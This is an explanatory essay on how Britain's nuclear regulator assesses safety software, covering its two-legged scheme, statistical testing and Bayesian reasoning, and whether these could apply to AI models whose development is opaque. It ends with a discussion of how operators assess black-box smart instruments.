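# Building regulatory confidence in AI whose development process is opaque

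## What do nuclear regulators ask of software before they trust it?

Nuclear power stations use software to watch for dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down when one arises. British operators must satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear safety regulator, with two kinds of evidence before they can rely on this software. The first concerns how the supplier made it: what specification the engineers worked from, which standards they followed, and who reviewed their work. The second comes from people independent of the supplier, who examine the finished product to assess whether it is fit for its job.

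Large AI models fit badly into this arrangement. A company trains such a model automatically on a vast body of data that outsiders rarely see, and nobody writes a specification that would let a reader predict what the model will do. An operator who wanted to use one in a plant could give the regulator little evidence about how the supplier made it. Whether other evidence could compensate depends on what regulators use production evidence for, which ONR has explained in some detail.

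### Safety cases and two sorts of failure

Responsibility for safety rests with the dutyholder, ONR's word for the organisation responsible for a nuclear site and its operations, usually the company that runs the plant. The dutyholder writes and owns a safety case, which ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), issued for consultation in July, describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. The standard site licence requires the dutyholder to have an adequate one. ONR thinks many safety cases have drifted from their purpose. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), it tries to turn them back into documents that operators use, rather than ones they produce mainly to satisfy the regulator.

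ONR's inspectors judge a safety case against published principles. Most of these are guidance rather than law, and a dutyholder may propose a different approach if it can show that the outcome would be equally safe. The scheme for software is therefore somewhat flexible, at least formally.

The scheme exists because software fails differently from hardware. A relay or a pump can fail because a part wears out. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that inspectors use for software (TAG 46, for "technical assessment guide"), treats such simple hardware failures as mostly random. Two identical components are unlikely to fail at the same moment without a common cause, so duplication is a good remedy. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000.

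Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out. A mistake has no effect until some combination of inputs triggers it. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Adding a second copy of the program hardly helps, because it contains the same mistake and will often receive the same inputs. If one copy fails on 1 demand in 100, the pair fails about as often.

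These sums use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed. If a shutdown system has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and is needed once a year, it would fail on average once in 10,000 years. How low the pfd must be depends on what the system does. Dutyholders sort safety functions by importance into categories A, B and C, and assign the systems that perform them a corresponding class, from class 1 (the most important) to class 3.

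### ESS.27 and its limits

The rule for software is principle ESS.27 in the current edition of ONR's safety assessment principles. ONR reproduces it in TAG 46 and explains that software has a separate rule because computer-based systems are usually too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment. An engineer can count how often relays of a given type have failed, but a newly written program has no such record. ONR instead accepts a demonstration with two "legs", production excellence and independent confidence building.

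A dutyholder has to go through the scheme for any claim better than a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.3, or three failures in ten demands. ONR deliberately set this threshold very low so that claims of around 1 in 10 would fall clearly within the scheme. It also limits how far a dutyholder can add up small claims to avoid the scheme. Where several low-integrity systems are each credited with some reduction of the same risk, ONR expects the combined credit to be no better than about 1 in 10, because it is hard to tell whether a shared software fault could defeat several of them together.

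At the other end, 1 in 10,000 is the best figure that ONR considers justifiable for any single computer-based safety system, though it could accept a better one if software engineering advances enough to support it. Both limits refer to conservative estimates. ONR wants 95 to 99% statistical confidence for such claims, whereas a 50% "best estimate" is usually enough for the risk model of the whole plant.

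### Production excellence

Production excellence covers everything from the initial specification to the commissioned system. ONR looks for design practice that meets current standards for safety software, a modern quality management system, and a testing programme that checks every function. Before the system goes to site, people who took no part in specifying or designing it verify that each phase of the work meets the requirements set by the previous phase. They then validate the whole system by testing the integrated hardware and software against the specification. After installation, a demonstration devised by someone outside the specification, design and manufacturing teams must show that the system performs correctly together with the plant. The testing programme also includes dynamic testing, which means running the complete system and observing what it does.

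Each of these checks refers back to something earlier, and the chain ends at the specification. ONR therefore wants unambiguous, comprehensive and verified specifications from the earliest stages of production. Without them, a tester can observe what the system does but has no agreed statement of what it should do.

ONR expects coding standards to limit nested program structures to a depth of four. The standards should rule out "tricks", meaning non-intuitive uses of the programming language. They should also rule out allocating memory while the program runs, because analysis tools then cannot check whether one variable overwrites another. Off-site tests should exercise every line of code at least once, with further coverage measures for the higher classes. A class 1 reactor system might run on site for 12 months before active commissioning. The dutyholder does not have to comply with international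 standards, but compliance greatly helps the case, and each departure must be justified.

Many of these rules reduce mistakes and also make the program easier for others to examine. ONR recommends building programs from small modules partly because this makes independent verification easier, and several constructions are forbidden because they obstruct analysis.

### Independent confidence building

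The independent checkers must come from outside both the supplier and the team that specified the system, and ONR wants them to use different methods from those teams wherever reasonably practicable. They search the final product for faults using methods such as static analysis, in which a tool examines the source code without running it. They check the design and production processes, including whether the specification was adequate and whether the engineers followed it. They also assess the supplier's entire testing programme and trace the tests back to the specification.

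Only the search for faults concerns the product alone. The independent team needs the supplier's records to check a process or trace a test, and it needs the source code for static analysis. ONR expects dutyholders to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code, whatever the class of the system. Both legs therefore depend on process evidence, and a closed development process damages both.

Statistical testing, which ONR highly recommends, can count towards either leg. The testers draw independent tests at random from the demands that the system will meet in service, in proportion to how often each occurs. To claim with 99% confidence that the system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. If the supplier has already done this testing, the independent team assesses it and need not repeat it.

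The independent checks should apply to the final delivered product, after the supplier has finished its own verification and validation. Few faults should remain by then, so ONR treats a significant number as casting doubt on the production process. Correcting those faults is not enough, because it doesn't show how many others the checks missed. The dutyholder also has to go back through the process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system meets its requirements.

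One leg cannot replace the other. The independent checks sample the product, and how much confidence a clean sample justifies depends on how likely faults were in the first place, which the production evidence addresses. ONR may require less of one leg if the other is extra strong, "but both legs need to be sound".

### Grading by class

How much of this a dutyholder has to do depends on the system's class. For the choice of techniques, ONR starts from IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety electronics and software, which ranks methods by four "safety integrity levels". ONR initially expects level 4 (the most demanding) for class 1, level 2 for class 2 and level 1 for class 3. The table gives the claims for each class and two examples of how the work grows.

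| Class | pfd claim ONR initially accepts | Best claim if the dutyholder meets the assessment criteria | Static analysis, for example | Who verifies and validates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | As class 2, plus boundary value analysis, formal inspections and run-time error behaviour | An independent department, ideally with separate line management |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | As class 3, plus control flow and data flow analysis | Competent people who took no part in the activity |
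| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Design review | Competent people who took no part in the activity |

A dutyholder can claim the better figure within a class by doing more to justify it. According to ONR, rigorous use of the full range of level 1 techniques plus a suitable selection from level 2 might justify a claim of 1 in 100. For class 1, suitably qualified people who did not carry out the independent checks must also justify the combination of checks as adequate and rigorous.

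The demands are much lighter for the lowest claims. For a claim of 1 in 10, information from an accredited independent test house may be enough to support the production case, provided that the dutyholder has assessed whether the information suits its own application. If an AI component with little production evidence is to enter a plant, it is most likely to do so at this level.

### Compensating activities, and three tests for a substitute

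Under ESS.27, if the assessment of the production process finds weaknesses, the dutyholder should carry out compensating activities and justify in the safety case both the choice of activities and their effectiveness. ONR insists on keeping these activities separate from the independent checks. A dutyholder may use the same broad technique for both, but the two uses have to differ enough from each other. For instance, static analysis with one tool could compensate for a weakness, and static analysis with a different tool could serve as an independent check.

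These rules yield three tests for any proposed substitute for missing production evidence. The list is an interpretation of TAG 46, as ONR does not provide one.

- It targets the specific weakness. If a supplier kept no records of its code reviews, a fresh review of the code bears on the gap directly, while another thousand hours of running the system bears on it only loosely.
- It differs from the independent checks. Otherwise the dutyholder counts the same evidence twice, and the second leg no longer tells the regulator anything new.
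- Somebody has shown that it works. ONR asks for a justification of effectiveness for compensating activities. For the techniques in the independent leg it goes further and wants a demonstration of adequacy before anyone applies them, with an especially comprehensive one for new and unproven techniques. Extending that stricter standard to a novel substitute for production evidence goes slightly beyond the text, but it would be odd to ask less of a method because it fills a bigger hole.

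The targeting test is the difficult one to apply when development is opaque. ONR wrote the rule for cases where an assessor has examined the production process and found something wrong. When the process is closed, the assessor knows that evidence is missing but not what it would have shown, so there may be no specific weakness to target. Dutyholders already face a mild version of this problem when they buy off-the-shelf devices from manufacturers who will not share their files.

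### Where the scheme came from

The arguments behind the scheme go back to Sizewell B, the pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast whose primary protection system is computerised. ONR recalls that justifying the risk reduction required of the reactor's protection was a major issue during design and construction. The protection had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10 million, a thousand times better than today's limit for any single computer-based system. The designers met this requirement with two systems, typically with 1 in 1,000 from the primary and 1 in 10,000 from the secondary. Those figures can be multiplied only if the two systems do not tend to fail on the same demands. The justification for this relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple and hardware-based.

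ONR still considers it an open question, despite a good deal of research, whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent in this way. Where a function's probability of failure must be lower than 1 in 10,000, ONR still expects the second line of protection to be a simple hardware system, although it will consider two diverse computer systems as a special case.

A few years later, a study group reviewed the wider problem in the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997). The group thought that computers could make plants safer and noted that their record in safety-critical work had been good so far, but it worried about how to show in advance that a system would be safe. Physical systems mostly respond to a small change in conditions with a small change in behaviour, so an engineer can reason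 from the cases tested to the cases between them. Digital logic is discontinuous, so a program that handles one input correctly may mishandle a very similar one, which limits what anyone can conclude from successful tests. The group held that engineers have to presume design faults in almost any program, including quite small and simple ones, and that the reliability one can demonstrate for software is "quite modest". It also judged claims of extremely high reliability to be "not believable" where they rest on complete independence between diverse programs.

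Today's terms were in use by February 2008, when an earlier issue of TAG 46, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), listed "multi legged procedure", "production excellence" and "confidence building" among its keywords.

ONR is now revising this wording. It took comments on its draft principles until 18 September 2026, and the final version is expected in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). In the draft, EDS.21, a much shorter principle on "programmable safety systems", replaces ESS.27. ONR (2026) says in the accompanying consultation document that the new name is meant to cover programmable logic chips as well as conventional software. ONR still wants a good production approach together with independent assessment of both the process and the resulting design. But EDS.21 leaves out compensating measures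 and statistical testing, so if the draft stands, only TAG 46 will contain rules on them. The current issue of TAG 46, Issue 7, is due for major review in December 2026, and no newer one had appeared by the start of that month.

### What other regulators ask for

Eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries, including ONR, maintain a shared account of their expectations in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission joins the task force's meetings and republishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory use. Like ONR, the task force starts from the conviction that nobody can assess safety software by verifying and testing the end product alone. It divides the evidence differently from ONR, into the product's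 characteristics, the quality of the development process, and the competence and qualifications of the staff. For software that already exists, convincing operating experience may add support.

ONR also expects dutyholders to demonstrate that the people involved are competent, but treats this as part of safety management, so the British scheme differs less than it seems to. Under its second heading, the task force asks for evidence about the process "actually executed" in every phase of the system's life, so a company's written procedures would not suffice by themselves. Staff competence is probably the easiest of the three for a secretive supplier to document, since a list of qualifications reveals little about the product. It would also be the least informative by itself, because competent people often write faulty software.

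The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also requires the licensee and the regulator to agree on a safety demonstration plan at the start of a project. The plan sets out the types of evidence, how and when the licensee will produce them, and how each contributes to the safety case. A buyer of a finished AI model is too late to do much of this, but the task force makes no exception for AI. It lists artificial intelligence, including machine learning, among the new technologies to which its positions "remain applicable", and it defines software to include all data that determine how a system carries out its calculations.

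### Training data, weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

In a machine-learning system, those data include the most important part of the system, its weights. Nearly all current AI uses neural networks, programs that compute an output by combining the input with these weights, which are a large set of numbers. Programmers write the code that does the combining, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. It feeds the network an example from a stock called the training data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next example. An inspector could check the surrounding code against every coding rule in TAG 46 and still learn almost nothing about how the system will behave, because its behaviour depends on the weights.

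The training data for a narrow model, such as one used to find weld defects in radiographs, may be a few thousand images that experts have labelled. A determined reviewer could look through them, and the labels at least record what the makers wanted the model to do in those cases.

Large language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict each next fragment of text from what comes before, using an enormous quantity of mostly unvetted text. The result is a network with billions of weights or more, and many abilities that the developer did not individually specify. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions or suits a particular task. Different companies may carry out the two stages. A nuclear supplier might fine-tune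 a model obtained from an AI developer and keep exemplary records of its own work, yet know very little about the pretraining that produced most of the model's abilities.

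## Why is testing the finished product not enough?

An operator who knows almost nothing about a model's pretraining can still test the finished product on thousands of realistic cases and count the failures, without the developer's help. At the reliability levels that ONR allows for software, the number of tests needed is large but manageable. But what the operator can conclude from a result with no failures depends on how likely the system was to be good before testing, and on assumptions that the tests cannot check.

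### How many tests?

If a protection system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, so passing that many is weak evidence that a system's pfd is below 1 in 10,000.

To claim with confidence C that the pfd is no worse than p, the tester needs a run so long that a system exactly at p would get through it with a probability of only 1 − C:

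(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of failure-free tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a pfd of 0.0001 at 99% confidence, this is −4.605 divided by −0.000100005, which gives ONR's figure of about 46,000. At 50% confidence it is about 6,900, which ONR rounds to 7,000.

| Claimed pfd | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
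| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

At one test a minute, 46,050 tests take 32 days. Each tenfold improvement in the claim costs ten times as many tests.

The formula applies only if there are no failures during testing. After one failure, a tester trying to show a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per demand with 99% confidence could extend the test from 4,603 demands to about 6,600 and still make the claim, if there were no more failures. British nuclear practice does not allow this, according to *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007). Any failure in testing is unacceptable whatever the statistics, so the supplier has to remove the fault and restart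 the count from zero. This is awkward for machine learning, because a model that classifies images will usually get some of them wrong, and retraining it to correct one error changes weights on which its other answers depend.

### The conditions behind the formula

ONR wants the tests to be independent, drawn at random in the proportions met in service (the operational profile), and each started with the system in an identical state. The tested system should have the same configuration as the one in the plant, and the testers need an "oracle", a reliable way to judge whether each response was right. ONR warns that the oracle can be hard to create, and that much of the effort goes into specifying the test profile and building the equipment to run it. It also restricts the method to systems that act on demand, not those that control something continuously.

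*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating software by running it, argues that a tester who falls slightly short of these conditions cannot assume that their claim is only slightly weaker. Software is discontinuous, so a small change in the pattern of inputs may cause a large change in the failure rate.

Some engineers think the whole method is a mistake. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that a program's chance of failure can change from one run to the next, unlike the odds on a throw of a die. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter goes up to 65,535, then returns to zero and causes a wrong output. This program would pass 65,535 tests in a row, far more than the 46,050 in the table, and fail the next. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started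 on 1 March 2016, it would have run for almost four years without a fault and then failed.

ONR's condition about the starting state partly answers this objection. If the testers reset the system before each test, and it is also reset before each demand at the plant, the counter never reaches its limit. But if only the testers reset it, they will never find a fault that will eventually occur at the plant. The objection is therefore strong against counting hours of ordinary use, but weaker against randomised tests of a system that starts afresh every time. A language model that handles each query separately would meet the condition more easily than one that carries earlier exchanges forward.

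The operational profile is probably the harder condition for AI to meet. A reactor shutdown system reads a limited set of instruments, and engineers can model how a pipe break would change the readings. To test a model that answers free-form questions, an operator has to predict what people will ask and how they will word it.

### Very high reliability is out of reach

ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 is modest compared with the requirements in some other industries. Civil aviation usually requires critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why testing cannot establish such a figure in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

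If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer who began with no opinion about its failure rate should put the chance that it will survive a further time t at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A failure-free run therefore justifies only even odds of another equally long. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years on one machine. Running many copies side by side would shorten the calendar time, but Daniels and Tudor argue that a million copies running for an hour each do not show that any of them would run for two hours.

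Fixing the faults found during testing doesn't help enough. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, that ratio had risen to 70. The program was improving, but each improvement took longer because testers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first. This leaves many faults that rarely cause failures, and some failures that tests never trigger.

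Butler and Finelli reached a similar view the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Daniels and Tudor cite the paper for the point that any statistically significant result requires a very large number of operating hours, which both critics and defenders of software statistics accept.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether a good development process could provide the confidence that testing can't. Suppose a company has used the same method on n earlier products, and all of them were reliable enough. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method and treats the products as comparable, the chance that the next one will be reliable enough too is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. That is respectable, but far from a guarantee of no more than one failure in a billion hours. Combining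 a good track record with a long failure-free test is better than either alone, but they judged the improvement would not be dramatic.

Littlewood and Strigini's argument weakens a common defence of process evidence as well as the case for relying on tests. Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, does not assign failure rates to software and focuses instead on how developers produce and verify it. Littlewood and Strigini thought the good-practice guidelines in an earlier edition fell far short of providing the assurance needed. The nuclear limit avoids the worst of this problem because designers plan plants so that no single program needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000.

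### Production evidence as a prior belief

Even at 1 in 10,000, where testing is practical, a confidence level is easy to misread. "99% confidence" means that a system no better than the claimed figure would have failed at least one test 99 times out of 100. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that this particular system is better than that figure. To work out that chance, an assessor also needs to know how common better systems were among those that might have been tested.

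A simplified example makes the difference clear. Suppose that a system is either good, with a pfd of 1 in 100,000, or bad, with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and that it passes 4,600 tests. A good system would manage this about 95.5% of the time and a bad one about 1% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds after testing = odds before testing × (0.99999 / 0.999)^4600

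The last factor is about 95, regardless of who made the system. An assessor estimates the odds before testing from all the other evidence, including evidence about how the system was made.

| Belief that the system is good, before testing | Belief after 4,600 clean tests | Chance of failure on the next demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 10% | 91% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1% | 49% | 1 in 1,900 |

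All three assessors have seen the same tests, but their estimates for the next demand differ almost fiftyfold. The bottom row assumes that 1% of systems are good. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are then good, and about 95 of those pass. The other 9,900 are bad, and about 99 of them pass by luck. A system that has passed is therefore slightly more likely to be bad than good.

More testing can make up for a poor starting point, but how much more depends on how bad the bad system is. An assessor who starts from 1% needs about 11,500 clean tests in all to reach the belief that the 90% assessor reached after 4,600, which is only two and a half times as many. This example is generous to an operator who hopes to make up for missing production evidence with more testing, because the bad system is a hundred times worse than the good one and so is fairly easy to catch. If the bad system instead had a pfd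 of 1 in 10,000, the assessor who starts from 1% would need about 126,000 clean tests to reach the same belief.

The bigger problem is justifying the starting figure. A supplier's records of specifications, reviews and corrected faults give an assessor some grounds for starting high or low. When the development process is closed, the assessor has no good grounds for choosing any figure, whether 1% or 90%.

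Nuclear assessors don't have good grounds for exact numbers either. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes what happened at Sizewell B. The software in the primary protection system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence, which included the quality of the production process, testing and static analysis, supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the simpler secondary system. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence. Extensive statistical testing directly supported it only after the reactor was licensed. According to Bishop and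 colleagues, nobody had clear answers about how confident the assessors were in the accepted figure, or how far their confidence in the original one had fallen short.

Researchers have known about this weakness for a long time. *Software Reliability and Dependability*, a research roadmap by Littlewood and Strigini, lists "injecting some rigour" into the use of process evidence among its priorities. In the nuclear scheme, production evidence serves as a prior belief, but engineers mostly set that belief by judgement rather than calculation.

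### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues looked for a way to use such judgements without asking experts for more than they can honestly give. A full Bayesian calculation requires the expert's probability for every possible value of the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Few experts can provide that, and the result may depend heavily on details they made up to fill the gaps.

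Their method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less from the expert. The expert states only one figure and a degree of confidence in it, for instance "I am 99% sure that the pfd is no worse than 0.0005". Many patterns of belief fit that statement, and the calculation uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Before any testing, the worst pattern that the statement allows puts the 99% exactly at a pfd of 0.0005 and the remaining 1% at a pfd of 1, a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105. Almost all of this comes from the 1% of doubt, so an expert who is 99% sure of 1 in 2,000 can safely claim only about 1 in 95. Sizewell B's assessors seemed at one stage to reason that they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 and could therefore treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. On prior belief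 alone, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure.

A little testing quickly lowers the pfd that the expert can safely claim. One success rules out a system that always fails, so in the worst case the 1% of doubt must fall on a lower pfd. After 50 tests without a failure, the most damaging value is roughly 1 in 50, which is high enough to matter but low enough that such a system would pass all 50 tests more than a third of the time. The pfd the expert can safely claim falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573, close to the figure in the original statement.

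After that, however many more tests the system passes, the safe claim never gets better than 0.0005, because the worst pattern allows no belief in anything lower. Bishop and colleagues found this too strict and proposed that the expert also grant some chance, however small, that the system has no faults. Enough clean testing can then support any claim. An expert might justify granting that chance by pointing to a very simple function, a simple design and some formal verification of correctness.

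All of those reasons depend on knowing how engineers designed and checked the system. They would be hard to offer for a large pretrained model, whose makers themselves expect it to make mistakes. Without such reasons, testing can increase an assessor's confidence in a figure they were already prepared to state, but it cannot support a better one. An assessor who won't commit to any starting belief can conclude nothing from testing, because for any number of clean tests, some starting belief makes the result look like luck. The observer with "no opinion" in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation avoids this problem only because the calculation represents ignorance as one particular distribution of beliefs.

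### When a second leg helps

The calculations so far assume that the tests are sound. But testers can be wrong about the operational profile, or use an oracle that misses failures, and they can't detect either error from the number of clean tests. This is a reason to want a second, different argument.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, first presented in an earlier version in 2003, tried to work out how much a second argument adds. They treat each leg as evidence plus assumptions, together supporting a claim. Let a be the chance that the claim is false even though the evidence is favourable and the assumptions hold, and let d be the chance that the assumptions are false. If the claim fails whenever its assumptions do, which is deliberately pessimistic, the total doubt is at most

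a(1 − d) + d

If a and d are both 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence is 81%. More testing reduces a but not d, so even an endless run of tests without a failure would raise the confidence only to 90%.

If a second testing leg of equal strength rests on different assumptions, the claim loses all support only when both sets of assumptions are false. If r is the chance of that and a is the doubt left by one sound leg, the total doubt is a(1 − r) + r. This pessimistically assumes that two sound legs are no better than one.

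- If r is 1%, as it would be for unrelated assumptions, confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%.
- If r is 5%, because the assumptions tend to fail together, it rises to 85.5%.
- If r is 10%, so that one set is never false without the other, it stays at 81% and the second leg has added nothing.

Combining legs of different kinds can give more confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood paired a testing leg that gives 81% confidence with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which gives 90% because the specification might be wrong. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are unrelated. But if the assumptions always hold or fail together, the same formula gives 90%, the same as the proof alone.

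They doubted that the assumptions would be unrelated in practice. Someone who finds that the tests did not represent real use has reason to doubt the specification too, because both mistakes suggest a poor understanding of what the system is for. They also mentioned a study of more than a century of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light, which found repeated overconfidence despite independent laboratories and peer review.

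Littlewood and Wright modelled the links between the same two legs, testing and verification, in more detail. In one example, the assessor is 80% sure that the specification is correct, and the system passes both the verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt that the probability of failure on demand is better than 1 in 1,000 depends on whether the oracle is still right when the specification is wrong. If it is, the doubt is about 0.0002; if the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times greater. With less extreme links and different starting beliefs, two legs that each left a doubt of 0.12 on their own left a doubt of 0.045 together.

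If a model has no specification, the operator might write its own account of what the model should do, use it to compensate for the missing evidence about how the model was developed, and then use it again to grade the independent tests. Any mistake in that account would affect both kinds of evidence, so the tests would add much less than they seem to.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where favourable evidence makes an assessor less confident. In one, the assessor starts out 99.6% sure of the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up 66.8% sure. Such a long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable, or that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, misses failures. If the assessor thinks a bad oracle makes a bad specification more likely, and a bad specification makes a bad system more likely, the run can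 lower their confidence in the claim.

More surprisingly, combining two legs of positive evidence can leave an assessor less confident than one leg alone. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence would reach 96.6% after a successful verification alone, and 99.96% after 10,006 clean tests alone. Both together give 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold.

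This happens because the assessor believed beforehand that a system built to a correct specification almost certainly has at least one small fault, and that verification against a correct specification would nearly always expose it. A pass is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct but certain if it is wrong, because Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that anything passes against a wrong specification. After a pass, the assessor's probability that the specification and oracle are both wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%, which makes the tests less valuable.

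Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the starting beliefs behind this effect look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever hold them. In the model they could not find a case of the reverse, where adding clean tests to a successful verification did harm, though the gain was sometimes negligible. I don't expect the effect to be common, but the reasoning behind it is ordinary, since people who see a perfect score on an exam sometimes doubt the exam.

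### Three readings of the British scheme

None of these calculations describes ONR's scheme exactly, because ONR has not said precisely what each leg is supposed to establish. Adelard, the safety consultancy where Bishop and Bloomfield also worked, studied for ONR whether existing guidance would suit machine learning. The resulting report, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), identifies three ways to interpret how production excellence and independent confidence building fit together.

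On one reading, each leg separately shows that the software is fit for purpose, and having both adds confidence because they happen to differ. This reading is closest to Bloomfield and Littlewood's two legs. It implies that an operator without production evidence would lose the extra confidence but still have an adequate case, which is hard to reconcile with ONR's insistence that both legs be sound.

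Alternatively, production excellence shows fitness for purpose, and the independent team does only partial checks, concentrating on the places where that case looks weak. A closed development process would leave the operator without its main argument and the checkers without a guide to where to look.

Another possibility is that production excellence shows only that the process and its outputs, such as designs and test plans, were excellent, while the independent checks show that the product is fit for purpose. This view fits most naturally with treating production evidence as a prior belief. Without production evidence, the independent checks would still count, but nobody could say how strongly a clean result supported the claim that the product is fit for purpose.

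Adelard found support for more than one of these in ONR's wording. TAG 46 describes the independent leg in one place as a thorough assessment of fitness for purpose, but its wording elsewhere suggests something less complete. A sentence on the scheme's philosophy describes the two legs without explaining how confidence in one should affect the other.

Adelard considered the safety principles strong and did not propose to replace the two legs, but it said the rationale behind the principles was missing, which had hampered its attempt to apply them to AI. Individual techniques also lack a stated rationale. Standards recommend particular methods for particular levels of reliability, but there is little theory connecting, say, a clean static analysis to a given pfd. For conventional software, assessors can rely on long experience of which methods tend to produce good systems. They have no such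 experience with a new technology, and without a stated rationale they cannot work out what an equivalent method would have to achieve. Adelard recommended that ONR model the different readings, with varying assumptions about errors and sources of doubt, to see which lead to better regulatory decisions, and include training data in the exercise. It also asked for principles on when a regulator needs access to a system's internal details and what could make up for not having it.

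## What have regulators done when a supplier's process was closed to them?

Nuclear plants use many small instruments to measure pressure, temperature and flow. Most once relied on analogue electronics, but analogue versions are becoming hard to buy, and manufacturers now sell "smart" ones that contain a microprocessor and software. The manufacturers design these devices for general industry, sell them as black boxes and treat the software as a trade secret. ONR still applies both legs of its scheme to them, so British operators have had to find ways to judge software that they did not commission or see being written.

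The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists several reasons why makers keep their design documents to themselves. They want to protect their intellectual property, they worry that an assessor might find something wrong, and answering questions takes time. They also think an existing certificate should be enough, and the nuclear industry buys too few devices to have much influence over them. AI developers could give the same reasons.

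### The questionnaire and the gaps

British operators start with Emphasis, a questionnaire from a research body called the Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum (CINIF). EDF, which chairs CINIF, says its members include both the licensees and ONR. The questionnaire has more than 300 questions, derived from IEC 61508, about the maker's quality management and how it developed the hardware and software. The maker answers each question briefly, with supporting documents, and an independent assessor judges the answers.

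According to Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, ONR expects the licensee's assessors to see the maker's confidential evidence, often under a non-disclosure agreement. The assessors can therefore examine a process that is closed to the public.

Assessors expect to find gaps. Few instrument makers could show that they had followed the IEC 61508 lifecycle, according to an article on the questionnaire in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. If a gap is minor, ONR may accept other evidence that the assessor has already seen. For example, staff CVs might make up for the lack of a formal training programme if the dutyholder explains why the gap is minor and why the CVs are enough.

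A more serious gap needs a compensating activity. Saopraseuth, Wienhold and colleagues (2019), in *Emphasis Class 1 and Class 2 Assessment*, give some typical examples:

- If the maker has no formal configuration management, meaning a system for tracking which version of each part belongs to which product, it must introduce one.
- If the maker cannot show that its tests cover the requirements, it must trace each requirement to a test and justify any that it did not test directly.
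- If the requirements and design documents are unavailable, the licensee can work backwards from the source code to establish what the program does, provided that it can get the code.

ONR also allows a maker to improve its design documents after the event, but only where sound work already exists to be documented.

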